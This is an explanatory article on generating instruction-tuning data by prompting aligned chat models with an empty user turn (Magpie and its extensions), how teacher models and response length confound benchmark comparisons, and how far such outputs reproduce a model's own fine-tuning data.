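# Instruction data generated from a chat model's own template, and how a teacher model's outputs confound benchmark comparisons

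## Instruction tuning, chat templates and earlier synthetic data

Instruction tuning teaches a large language model to carry out requests by training it to imitate examples of requests paired with responses. It follows pre-training, a far larger first stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 models by converting a large multilingual body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and training the network to predict each token from the ones before it, a task called next-token prediction. Pre-training produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions as an assistant turns the base model into an aligned model, also called a chat or instruct model.

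People wrote the first instruction datasets, but since about 2022 a growing share of the examples has come from language models, which produce text cheaply and in large quantities. When two datasets contain answers from different models, a benchmark that compares the datasets also compares those models, and it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the dataset and how much from the model that wrote the answers.

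Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that base and aligned models both continue a sequence of tokens. They differ in which continuations are probable. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 descriptions of 119 language tasks and found that it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and often failed to stop. It scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. After fine-tuning on about 52,000 instructions, it scored 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version.

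### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

The usual method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given instructions. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where D is the dataset, |D| the number of pairs in it, x an instruction, y its response and θ the model's weights. The sum runs over all pairs, so the loss is the average negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the instruction and the tokens before it. Suppose a response has two tokens and the model assigns them 0.8 and 0.5. The response then has probability 0.4 and contributes 0.92 to the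 sum (using natural logarithms). If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.21.

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the response y in the dataset, including its length, layout and mistakes. The formula has no term for whether y is a good response.

The instruction appears in the formula only as a condition. A training program could also compute the loss on the instruction's tokens, but many leave these out, a practice known as masking, because users supply the instructions when the model is in service and learning to predict them is of little direct use. The masked tokens still enter the model as context for the response. Wang and colleagues set the weight of the prompt to zero, and LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of an early open chatbot, describes a loss computed only on the chatbot's output.

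### Chat templates

An aligned model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which fixed marker tokens show where each speaker's text begins and ends. The arrangement of these markers is the chat template. For Llama 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists a marker for the start of the text, a pair that encloses the name of a role (system, user or assistant) to form a header, and a marker for the end of a message.

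Meta also gives a short example. The prompt starts with the start-of-text marker and a system header. Two lines then give the model's knowledge cut-off (December 2023) and the current date (23 July 2024), followed by the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and an end-of-message marker. The user's turn consists of a user header, the question "What is the capital of France?" and another end-of-message marker. The prompt ends with an assistant header. A blank line follows every header. The model continues from there, perhaps with "The capital of France is Paris." and a final end-of-message marker, at which the software stops generating and waits for the user. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, developers have to reproduce this format exactly for the model to work well.

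*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an aligned model an empty user turn to fill in. It splits the chat template into two parts. The pre-query template comes just before the user's text, and in Llama 3 it is the user header. The post-query template comes between the user's text and the response, and consists of an end-of-message marker and the assistant header.

### Teachers, students and preferences

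Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A teacher that writes the responses is called a response generator, and it may be a different model from the one that wrote the instructions.

Distillation from text is SFT on responses the teacher wrote, so it requires only those responses. Distillation from probabilities trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. After "The capital of France is", for example, the teacher's text shows only that it chose "Paris", while its probabilities also show how likely every other token was. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Below, "distillation" means distillation from text unless probabilities are mentioned.

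Many developers add a stage of training on preferences between responses. They can use a reward model, which is trained to score responses by predicted human preference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. DPO needs no reward model during training, but developers can use one to pick the pairs beforehand. In *Magpie*, Xu and colleagues sampled five responses per instruction and took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

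### Instruction data before 2024

OpenAI hired annotators to write both instructions and correct responses for InstructGPT, and kept the data private. Public counterparts include Dolly, from Databricks, and Open Assistant, a crowdsourced project. Writing such data by hand is slow and expensive, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) still lists the cost of expert annotation among the main reasons for having models generate data. Wang and colleagues observed that human writers tend towards tasks already popular in language research, and *WizardLM* (2023) argues that they write too few difficult instructions, because few annotators are experts and hard questions are tiring to invent.

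Some datasets take their instructions from logged conversations, so nobody has to write them specially. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and LMSYS gathered about 70,000 of them to train Vicuna. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to the release of their transcripts. The first million conversations run from April 2023 to May 2024. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that a later release extends to July 2025 and includes newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1. These requests come from real people, but not from a representative sample of them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of the conversations and found that 62% concerned creative writing. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of user messages as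 toxic.

In a third approach, a model writes the instructions, starting from material that people supply. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks with their labmates. At each step, their program showed GPT-3 eight example instructions, six from the human seeds and two from earlier output, and asked for new ones. The program kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7. GPT-3 then wrote the responses. An expert who checked 200 examples judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the responses to be correct.

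*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, used the same 175 seeds with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and generated its data for less than $500. The student's answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to the teacher's short outputs.

Evol-Instruct, the method in *WizardLM*, has ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions over four rounds. Five of its six rewriting prompts make an instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps. The sixth is for creating a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT also wrote the responses. To make the comparison fair, the developers replaced Alpaca's original responses with ChatGPT's, an early precaution against confusing the effect of the instructions with that of the teacher.

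Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, started UltraChat from 30 broad topics, the 10,000 most frequent entities in Wikipedia, 20 types of writing and 10,000 passages from the web, rather than from seed questions in the strict sense. ChatGPT turned this material into opening questions, and two copies of it then continued the conversation, one as user and one as assistant. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's role when given only the dialogue so far, so the prompts had to keep restating that it was the user.

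| Dataset | Origin of the instructions | Writer of the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Human experts | People | 15,011 pairs |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced | People | 46,283 conversations |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | About 70,000 conversations, as used for Vicuna |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 1,039,785 conversations |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 seeds | GPT-3 | 52,445 instructions |
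| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 pairs |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, from Alpaca | ChatGPT | About 250,000 instructions |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT, from topics, entities and texts | ChatGPT | 1,468,352 conversations |

OpenAI models wrote the responses in every row except the first two, but the models differed, and text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 are teachers of very different ability. Later studies often use other versions of these datasets, such as a cleaned UltraChat of 208,000 conversations.

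Seeds limit variety because a model shown a few examples and asked for more tends to stay close to them. *Magpie* makes this criticism and adds that the diversity of synthetic data tends to fall as a dataset grows. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this, since many of their generated instructions had low ROUGE-L overlap with the closest seed. But ROUGE-L compares wording, and two instructions can describe much the same task in different words. Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Evol-Instruct also all derive from the same 175 tasks from one university laboratory, so pooling them adds less variety than their combined size suggests.

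### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

In most studies of these datasets, researchers fine-tune the same base model on each dataset and compare the resulting students on two benchmarks. In both benchmarks, a language model acting as judge decides whether the student's response or a fixed reference model's response is better.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what visitors asked Alpaca's public demo. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference responses, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the student's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. The reference model scores 50% against itself by construction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own aligned version of its 8-billion-parameter model, has a win rate of 22.6%.

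The judge favours long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much by asking one GPT-4 Turbo model to be either concise or detailed: its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is the length-controlled (LC) win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions,

P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

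in which the model term stands for the difference in quality between the two models, the length term for the difference in length between the two responses, and the instruction term for how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction the same model ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity remains. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the length requested from a single model moved its LC win rate between 23% and 29%, a gap as large as some that researchers report between datasets.

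Arena-Hard consists of 500 harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring groups. Each model's answers are compared with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer first and then rates the two models' answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. Studies of instruction data usually report the Arena-Hard win rate without correcting for length.

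Both benchmarks were standard in studies from 2024 and 2025, and they work well enough for small student models. They are not suitable for testing current frontier models, which are far more capable than the GPT-4 versions used as reference and judge.

### Confounds

A confound is a second difference between two conditions that could explain a result credited to the first difference. Dubois and colleagues treat response length as a confound, because a model may win by answering better or by writing more, and the plain win rate cannot separate the two. The teacher model can also be a confound. A student model trained on Alpaca and one trained on WildChat learn from different instructions and different OpenAI models, and either difference could account for a gap in their scores.

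## How an empty user turn yields an instruction and a response

Magpie, which Xu and colleagues published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, uses one aligned model to write both the instructions and the responses, an approach they call self-synthesis. It starts from the chat template alone, whereas Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat all start from material that people chose.

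### The two steps

Xu and colleagues write the input to an aligned model as

x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

where T_pre is the pre-query template, q the user's query, T_post the post-query template, and ⊕ joins sequences end to end.

Step 1 gives the model only T_pre. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process. The probability of a given query, p(q | T_pre), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, just as for a response.

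Generation stops when the model produces the token that ends a turn. The model is likely to write something a user might type, even though the input doesn't ask for an instruction, because a user's message follows the user header in the conversations used for instruction tuning. Since the software samples tokens at random, running the same input many times gives many different queries.

Step 2 puts the query into the full template, between T_pre and T_post, and the model generates a response as it would to a query from a person.

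One instruction that Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced this way is "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?" The model's input and output are shown below, including the start-of-text marker and blank lines of Meta's format.

| Step | What the model receives | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-text marker; user header; blank line | What does "sdrawkcaB" mean?; end-of-message marker |
| 2 | Start-of-text marker; user header; blank line; What does "sdrawkcaB" mean?; end-of-message marker; assistant header; blank line | A response, perhaps that the word is "Backwards" spelled in reverse; end-of-message marker |

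The dataset keeps the question and the response without the template markers. Anyone who trains a student model on the pair wraps it in the student's own template, which may differ from the teacher's.

The end-of-message marker that closes Step 1 is also the first token of the post-query template. If the software did not stop generation there, the model would probably continue with the assistant header and then the response, so a single pass could produce the whole pair. Keeping the steps separate lets a developer sample instructions and responses with different settings, discard bad instructions before generating responses to them, and use a different model to write the responses. For MagpieLM, two student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues selected instructions from their Magpie datasets and had Google's Gemma-2-9b-it answer them.

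### Why the method needs control of the template

Step 1 works only if the input ends right after the user header, which hosted chat services usually do not allow. A customer sends a list of messages, each with a role, and the provider's software adds the markers, including the assistant header at the end. If the customer sends an empty user message, the model receives T_pre followed directly by T_post and replies as the assistant to a blank message.

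Typing the markers into the message does not help. PyTorch's documentation warns that the software treats a special token typed by hand as normal text. In its example, a typed start marker becomes three ordinary tokens instead of one reserved token. The model has learned what follows the reserved token, so the ordinary tokens do not have the same effect.

For these reasons people usually run Magpie on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The documentation of distilabel, a library for generating training data, shows the usual setup, in which the user loads Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a local machine and names the pre-query template to send. A service that accepted raw token sequences would also work. Step 2 is an ordinary request, so a closed commercial model can write the responses in a Magpie dataset even though it could not have supplied the instructions.

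Even with access to the template, some models need extra steps to produce clean output. According to the project's README file, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the method works well without adjustment on Llama 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Phi 3. Llama 3.1 needs a routine that suppresses formatting symbols during generation, and Gemma-2 needs a filter that removes bad instructions before Step 2. For older families such as Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, the README describes the expected result only as "something interesting" and suggests that users may have to write their own filters.

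### Sampling settings

Two settings control how random the sampling is. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 1.25 changes them to 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13. The other setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so at p = 1 it removes nothing.

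To generate instructions, Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 and top-p values from 0.99 to 1.0. Every run of Step 1 has the same input, so all the variety comes from sampling. In a trial of nine combinations, higher values made the instructions much more diverse and somewhat harder, but slightly lowered their rated quality. No combination was best on all three measures, so they mixed them. For the dataset from the 8B model, they generated 300,000 instructions at each of the nine combinations and another 300,000 in total at a temperature of 1.25. For the 70B model, they used four combinations, with no top-p limit at a temperature of 1.0 and the tightest limit, 0.99, at 1.25.

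Even a top-p of 0.99 matters because an instruction consists of many tokens. If the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 50-token instruction sampled without the limit has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them. A single odd token can also spoil the text that follows, because the model conditions every later token on it.

The researchers generated responses with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Their intuition was that this token is more likely to come from the model's training data, but they did not compare greedy responses with sampled ones. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), a report by the CodeFuse and Ling teams at the Chinese company Ant Group, recommends greedy decoding for the same reason, also without a test. A simpler argument for greedy decoding is that the instructions already supply the variety and each needs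 only one response, so randomness in Step 2 would mainly add mistakes.

### Scale and cost

Xu and colleagues ran Magpie on two Llama 3 models, using a server with four A100 GPUs.

| | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| Pairs | 3 million | 1 million |
| Time for instructions | 1.55 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Time for responses | 50 hours | 150 hours |
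| Total GPU hours | 206 | 614 |
| Cost per 1,000 pairs | $0.12 | $1.10 |

At these prices, generating all of Magpie-Air costs about $360 and Magpie-Pro about $1,100. Alpaca cost nearly $10 per thousand examples, but its makers paid a commercial service in early 2023, when prices were higher.

Generating the instructions takes only 2 to 3% of the total time. The 8B model produced about 540 per second. A developer can therefore generate far more instructions than needed, keep the best and generate responses only for those. For these two datasets, the researchers generated responses to every instruction and filtered afterwards, partly because some of their filters score the response.

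The timings cover only Steps 1 and 2. They exclude rating and filtering the pairs, which requires further runs of other models. They also exclude training the teacher, which Meta trained on more than 10 million examples after pre-training. Magpie needs little compute because it starts from a model that Meta had already aligned.

The researchers later applied the method to Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 models, and the combined datasets contain over 11 million conversations.

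### Steering with a system prompt

A system prompt can steer the query the model generates because it comes before the user header and is part of the model's context. The prompt that Xu and colleagues wrote for mathematics describes an AI assistant that gives step-by-step guidance, and includes the sentence "The user will ask you a wide range of complex mathematical questions." This makes mathematical questions more probable in the user's turn, even though the prompt is addressed to the assistant and contains no instruction to write a question. The researchers wrote similar prompts for code and translation. With a system prompt in Chinese, the model produced a request in Chinese to learn about the basic concepts and history of AI, and a Japanese prompt about mathematics sets both language and subject. Few of the instructions generated without steering require reasoning, so the researchers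 used steering to add 150,000 instructions on mathematics, code and reasoning.

When the researchers steered generation with a general system prompt borrowed from Vicuna, the instructions became easier and their rated quality fell, and they recommend leaving the system prompt out by default. They did not report the same comparison for the specialised prompts.

Sample outputs in distilabel's documentation show another problem: the generated user turn can refer to the system prompt. Given a prompt about a calculus tutor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began the user's turn with "That's me!" and then asked which kinds of calculation the assistant was best at. This reads like a reply to the system prompt and contains no problem to solve. Given a prompt about a florist's assistant, the model wrote a sensible question about worm-like creatures on roses but then mentioned the assistant's expertise "as a florist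 AI assistant". Real users don't normally see the system prompt and would seldom write that.

Using a specialised model is another way to get instructions on a particular subject. With no system prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 produced a request for a Python function that extracts the domain from each email address in a list, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct produced a geometry exercise about scaling a rectangle.

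The largest teacher in this line of work is Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on training a small language model, describes using the 405B model with system prompts to generate MagPie-Ultra, which had one million three-turn conversations before filtering. MagPie-Ultra gave better results than Magpie-Pro on most benchmarks, but the two datasets differ in teacher, system prompts, number of turns and filters, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences helped.

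### Further turns and preference pairs

To lengthen a conversation, Xu and colleagues added another user header after the first response and had the model generate a second instruction and response. Because the first question and answer were in its context, the model tended to write a follow-up. Sometimes the model, especially the 8B version, continued as the assistant instead, much as ChatGPT did when it played the user for UltraChat. To address this, the researchers added a system prompt explaining that the user will ask an initial question and then related ones. They made 300,000 two-turn conversations with each teacher. Students trained on them scored 0.6 points (Air) and 1.5 points (Pro) higher on Arena-Hard than students trained on single-turn data, but results on AlpacaEval 2 were mixed.

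Preference pairs require a change to Step 2. Greedy decoding would give the same response five times, so the researchers sampled the five responses at a temperature of 0.8, low enough to keep most of them sensible. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, then scored them. The researchers made 100,000 pairs with each teacher, using instructions selected for quality and a range of task types. A chosen response may still be poor if the other four were worse. The pairs also carry over any mistakes in the reward model's scores, because nobody checks them by hand.

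### Documents before the user header

Instructions about long texts are expensive to collect from people because they have to read the text first. In *LongMagpie*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) place a document D before the user header. Step 1 then samples from p(q | D ⊕ T_pre), and the model tends to generate a question about the document. They used educational web pages averaging about 1,600 tokens as the documents and a 70B Qwen2.5 model as the teacher.

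The model sometimes continued the document instead of asking a question, and smaller models did so more often. The researchers therefore kept only outputs that ended in a question mark and had no more than 1,500 characters. The question-mark rule also removes requests phrased as commands, such as "Summarise this article." That may be one reason the data contain few tasks with long answers, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

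A page of 1,600 tokens is short for models that can read over 100,000. After generating a question and answer, the researchers mixed the source document with up to ten randomly chosen ones, so that the student model had to find the relevant text among distractors. This lengthens the input without generating more text.

The comparison used a long-context version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned separately on each of several datasets. Each fine-tuned model's scores were averaged over three long-context benchmarks and, separately, over seven short tasks. One of the datasets, ChatQA, combines several existing sources, including answers from GPT-4.

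| Training data | Long-context average | Short-task average |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59.55 | 63.32 |
| ChatQA | 60.28 | 63.58 |
| LongMagpie without distractors | 60.19 | 63.20 |
| LongMagpie with up to 10 distractors | 62.56 | 62.37 |
| LongMagpie from a 7B teacher | 59.61 | 62.18 |
| LongMagpie mixed with UltraChat | 61.60 | 64.10 |

The lead of 2.28 points over ChatQA, which Gao and colleagues stress, depends on adding distractors, a step unrelated to the empty user turn. Without distractors, the student scored almost the same as one trained on ChatQA. The lead also depends on the teacher. When a 7B model wrote the data, the score fell by about three points, to the level of ordinary Magpie data with no long documents. The method still uses fewer tokens than the alternatives. ChatQA and LongAlign, another long-context dataset, required 10 to 13 times as many tokens per instruction to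 produce.

Training on long documents slightly weakened the student on short tasks. For the last row of the table, the researchers began each training sequence with a short instruction from UltraChat and then added long and short examples at random. This more than restored the short-task score but lowered the long-context average by about one point.

### Images

In *Oasis*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to models that accept images. They put an image without any text after the user header, and the model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, writes the text a user would have sent with it. The choice of images sets the subject, so medical scans lead to medical questions. Because no written prompt favours English, the outputs came in 46 languages.

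About half of the outputs were captions of the image. The researchers attribute this to earlier training on web data in which images and text alternate. A language model sorted the outputs and kept the 49.9% that contained an instruction. Further automatic checks tested whether the image held enough information to answer the question, and whether the question was clear, matched the image and made sense as language. Of the remaining instructions, 50.9% passed, leaving about a quarter of the original outputs. Training on data with checked instructions raised a student model's average score by one point compared with the same amount of unchecked data. Two attempts to filter the responses as well lowered the score.

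Zhang and colleagues added 500,000 of these examples to the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model for images and text. Its average over 14 benchmarks rose by 3.1, 1.8 or 3.2 points, depending on which of three language models it was built on. Some of the gain could come simply from having more data, so they also tried four other additions of the same size with one of the three language models. These gave averages between 51.6 and 54.9, compared with 56.1 for Oasis. But the datasets also differ in who or what wrote the text, so the 72B teacher may account for part of Oasis's advantage.

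Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Mining From Images*, use a much smaller teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and add a system prompt before the image. They found the system prompt essential because without it the model tended to write captions. Their prompts explicitly request a type of output, such as a question about one of the objects in the image. The template still ends at the user's turn, but the method is much closer to ordinary prompting.

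Kasoura and colleagues selected the 10,000 generated examples that a reward model scored highest. These examples have an average score of 1.75, which they take as a sign that most of the generated instructions are good. But the same reward model selected the examples, so their average is little evidence about the rest. Kasoura and colleagues did not train a student model, so the gain from their data is unknown.

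### Code

The most extensive use of Magpie for code is in *Every Sample Matters*. The Ant Group teams generated about 150 million question-answer pairs, 50 times as many as in Magpie-Air, for the coding model Ling-Coder-Lite. The pairs cover tasks such as writing code from a description, repairing and explaining code, generating test cases and predicting a program's output. In Step 1, the teams sent the usual pre-query template to an open-weight teacher that the paper does not name.

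The main change is that the developers used the Magpie pairs, which totaled 163 billion tokens, in the last stage of pre-training instead of in supervised fine-tuning, where such pairs are normally used. In this last stage, called annealing, the learning rate falls sharply and developers concentrate their best data. Half of the code in that stage was synthetic text. The finished model came first among models of similar size on 7 of 12 coding benchmarks. Before admitting any dataset, the developers checked that it improved a small 1-billion-parameter test model, but they published no separate result for the Magpie data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed to the final model's performance.

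## How much of the output is the model's own training data

Step 1 of Magpie depends on p(q | T_pre), the probability of a user's message given the user header. Fine-tuning with a masked loss never trains this probability directly, because the loss covers only the response. Meta masked the prompt tokens when it fine-tuned Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, yet the models write convincing user messages. To explain this, Xu and colleagues guessed that models keep an "implicit memorization" of what instructions look like, but they left the question to later research.

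A Magpie dataset contains new requests if the model has learned only what requests are generally like, but it is a partial copy of the developer's dataset if the model repeats the requests it was trained on. In Llama 3's case, the developer's dataset is private.

### Where a model could learn to write user messages

The simplest explanation is that many developers do not mask the loss on user messages, so the model is trained to produce them too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, point out that TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, computed the loss on all tokens by default. They took a Qwen2.5 model that they had already trained to repeat its training questions on request, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 new examples with and without masking. Their score for how much of the new questions' wording the model reproduced was 29.8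 without masking and 5.2 with it. They conclude that masking makes it infeasible to recover the questions. But they give no score for a model that never saw the questions, so it is unclear whether 5.2 is above chance.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) give that baseline in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned aligned models on about 5,000 maths or coding examples, asked each model for questions on a long list of topics, and counted how many training questions it reproduced almost word for word.

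| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |

Masking removed between half and about 70% of the increase, so the models still seem to learn the questions to some extent. The amounts are small, since 0.93% is fewer than 50 questions. Some of the remaining increase may be coincidence, because a model fine-tuned on a maths dataset writes more questions in that dataset's style, and a few will closely resemble real ones. Furukawa and Oprea did not check how often the models reproduced held-out questions from the same datasets.

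Another possibility is that the model learned to write instructions before fine-tuning began. The pre-training loss covers every token, and developers now include instruction data in the last part of pre-training, often called mid-training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model OLMo 2, between 11 and 17% of the model's mid-training mixture came from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The mixture also contained maths problems and solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

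Such data would teach a model to write instructions, but would not alone explain why the user header prompts the model to write one. Including the chat markers in mid-training would easily explain that link, but developers differ on whether to do so. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained with the markers from mid-training onward. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor to OLMo 2, reports a test of the same approach. The test model began to emit the markers unprompted, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The developers decided to remove the template from the mid-training data and separate the turns with line breaks.

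Even if the markers first appear in fine-tuning, a model has already learned something about their meaning from pre-training. Llama 3's header contains the ordinary word "user", which appears near questions and requests throughout the pre-training text.

The third candidate is that training on answers makes the questions more probable as a side effect. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, work out when this would happen. After one training step on the answer A to a question Q, the log-probability of the question changes by approximately

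Δ log P(Q) ≈ η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and each gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that probability fastest. If the two directions partly agree, their product is positive and the question becomes more likely, although the loss never included it. This is plausible because answers tend to repeat the vocabulary of their questions, and the same weights produce both. Barbero and colleagues call the argument speculation and did not measure the product in a real model.

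An experiment at OpenAI suggests a limit to this effect. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to sort enquiries from bank customers. They added an invented customer name and a four-digit code to some examples, and the model had to give the code in its response. When the masked input also showed the code, the model learned to copy it. If the code was then removed from the input, the model ranked the right one little better than chance among the 10,000 possible codes, even after 64 repetitions. When the training input left the code out, the typical code ranked first after 16 repetitions.

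Training evidently does little to make a model memorize a detail that it can copy from the question. The researchers looked for the codes in responses and did not sample user turns, so the result is only indirect evidence about Magpie. But it suggests that masked fine-tuning teaches a model the kinds of request in its data much better than the particular names and numbers.

### Searching OLMo 2's training data

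Checking whether a model's output repeats its training data requires access to that data, so Barbero and colleagues chose OLMo 2, whose developers published all of theirs, including the 939,344 question-answer pairs used for supervised fine-tuning. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with the opening of its chat template and sampled a question and an answer in one pass, at a temperature of 1. Then they searched the fine-tuning set for the example closest to each output.

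The first comparison treated the texts as strings of characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Google's developers had used a threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorisation in Gemini 2.5, and by that standard almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorised. A related measure that counts substitutions double led to the same conclusion.

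The researchers then sampled a million outputs and compared them by meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The researchers used Google's gemini-embedding-001 and measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. After inspecting pairs by hand, they set the threshold for memorisation at 0.95. They conservatively estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of what this method finds.

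In one of the paper's examples, the two similarity measures give quite different scores. The model generated a question about the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y, with five options. The fine-tuning set contains the same question with the same correct option, 5184, but with different wrong options and a different phrase before the explanation. The embedding similarity is 0.986, but the Levenshtein similarity is only 0.699, because a changed digit in a wrong option lowers the score as much as a changed digit in the question. Long outputs also tended to get lower Levenshtein scores.

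This pair is hard to explain as coincidence. The explanations in both texts have lost their superscripts, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64". A model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to make the same error.

### What a similarity of 0.95 means

Embeddings can also make the opposite error and match questions that differ. Barbero and colleagues published pairs from across the range of similarity scores, so readers can judge the threshold.

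| Similarity | The model's output | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of saris listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with other options |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza of 16 slices, with 4 left over | How many friends shared a pizza of 24 slices, with 8 left over |
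| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week, with a charge per mile | Cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | Number of days between the start of a class project and its deadline | Hours a professor needs to mark a class's projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send in the Clowns" |

The first two outputs look like copies with small changes. The model reproduced the sari question but not its correct answer. It chose the option 338, then gave a calculation that came to 324, while the correct price is 342. The embedding similarity barely reflects this mistake.

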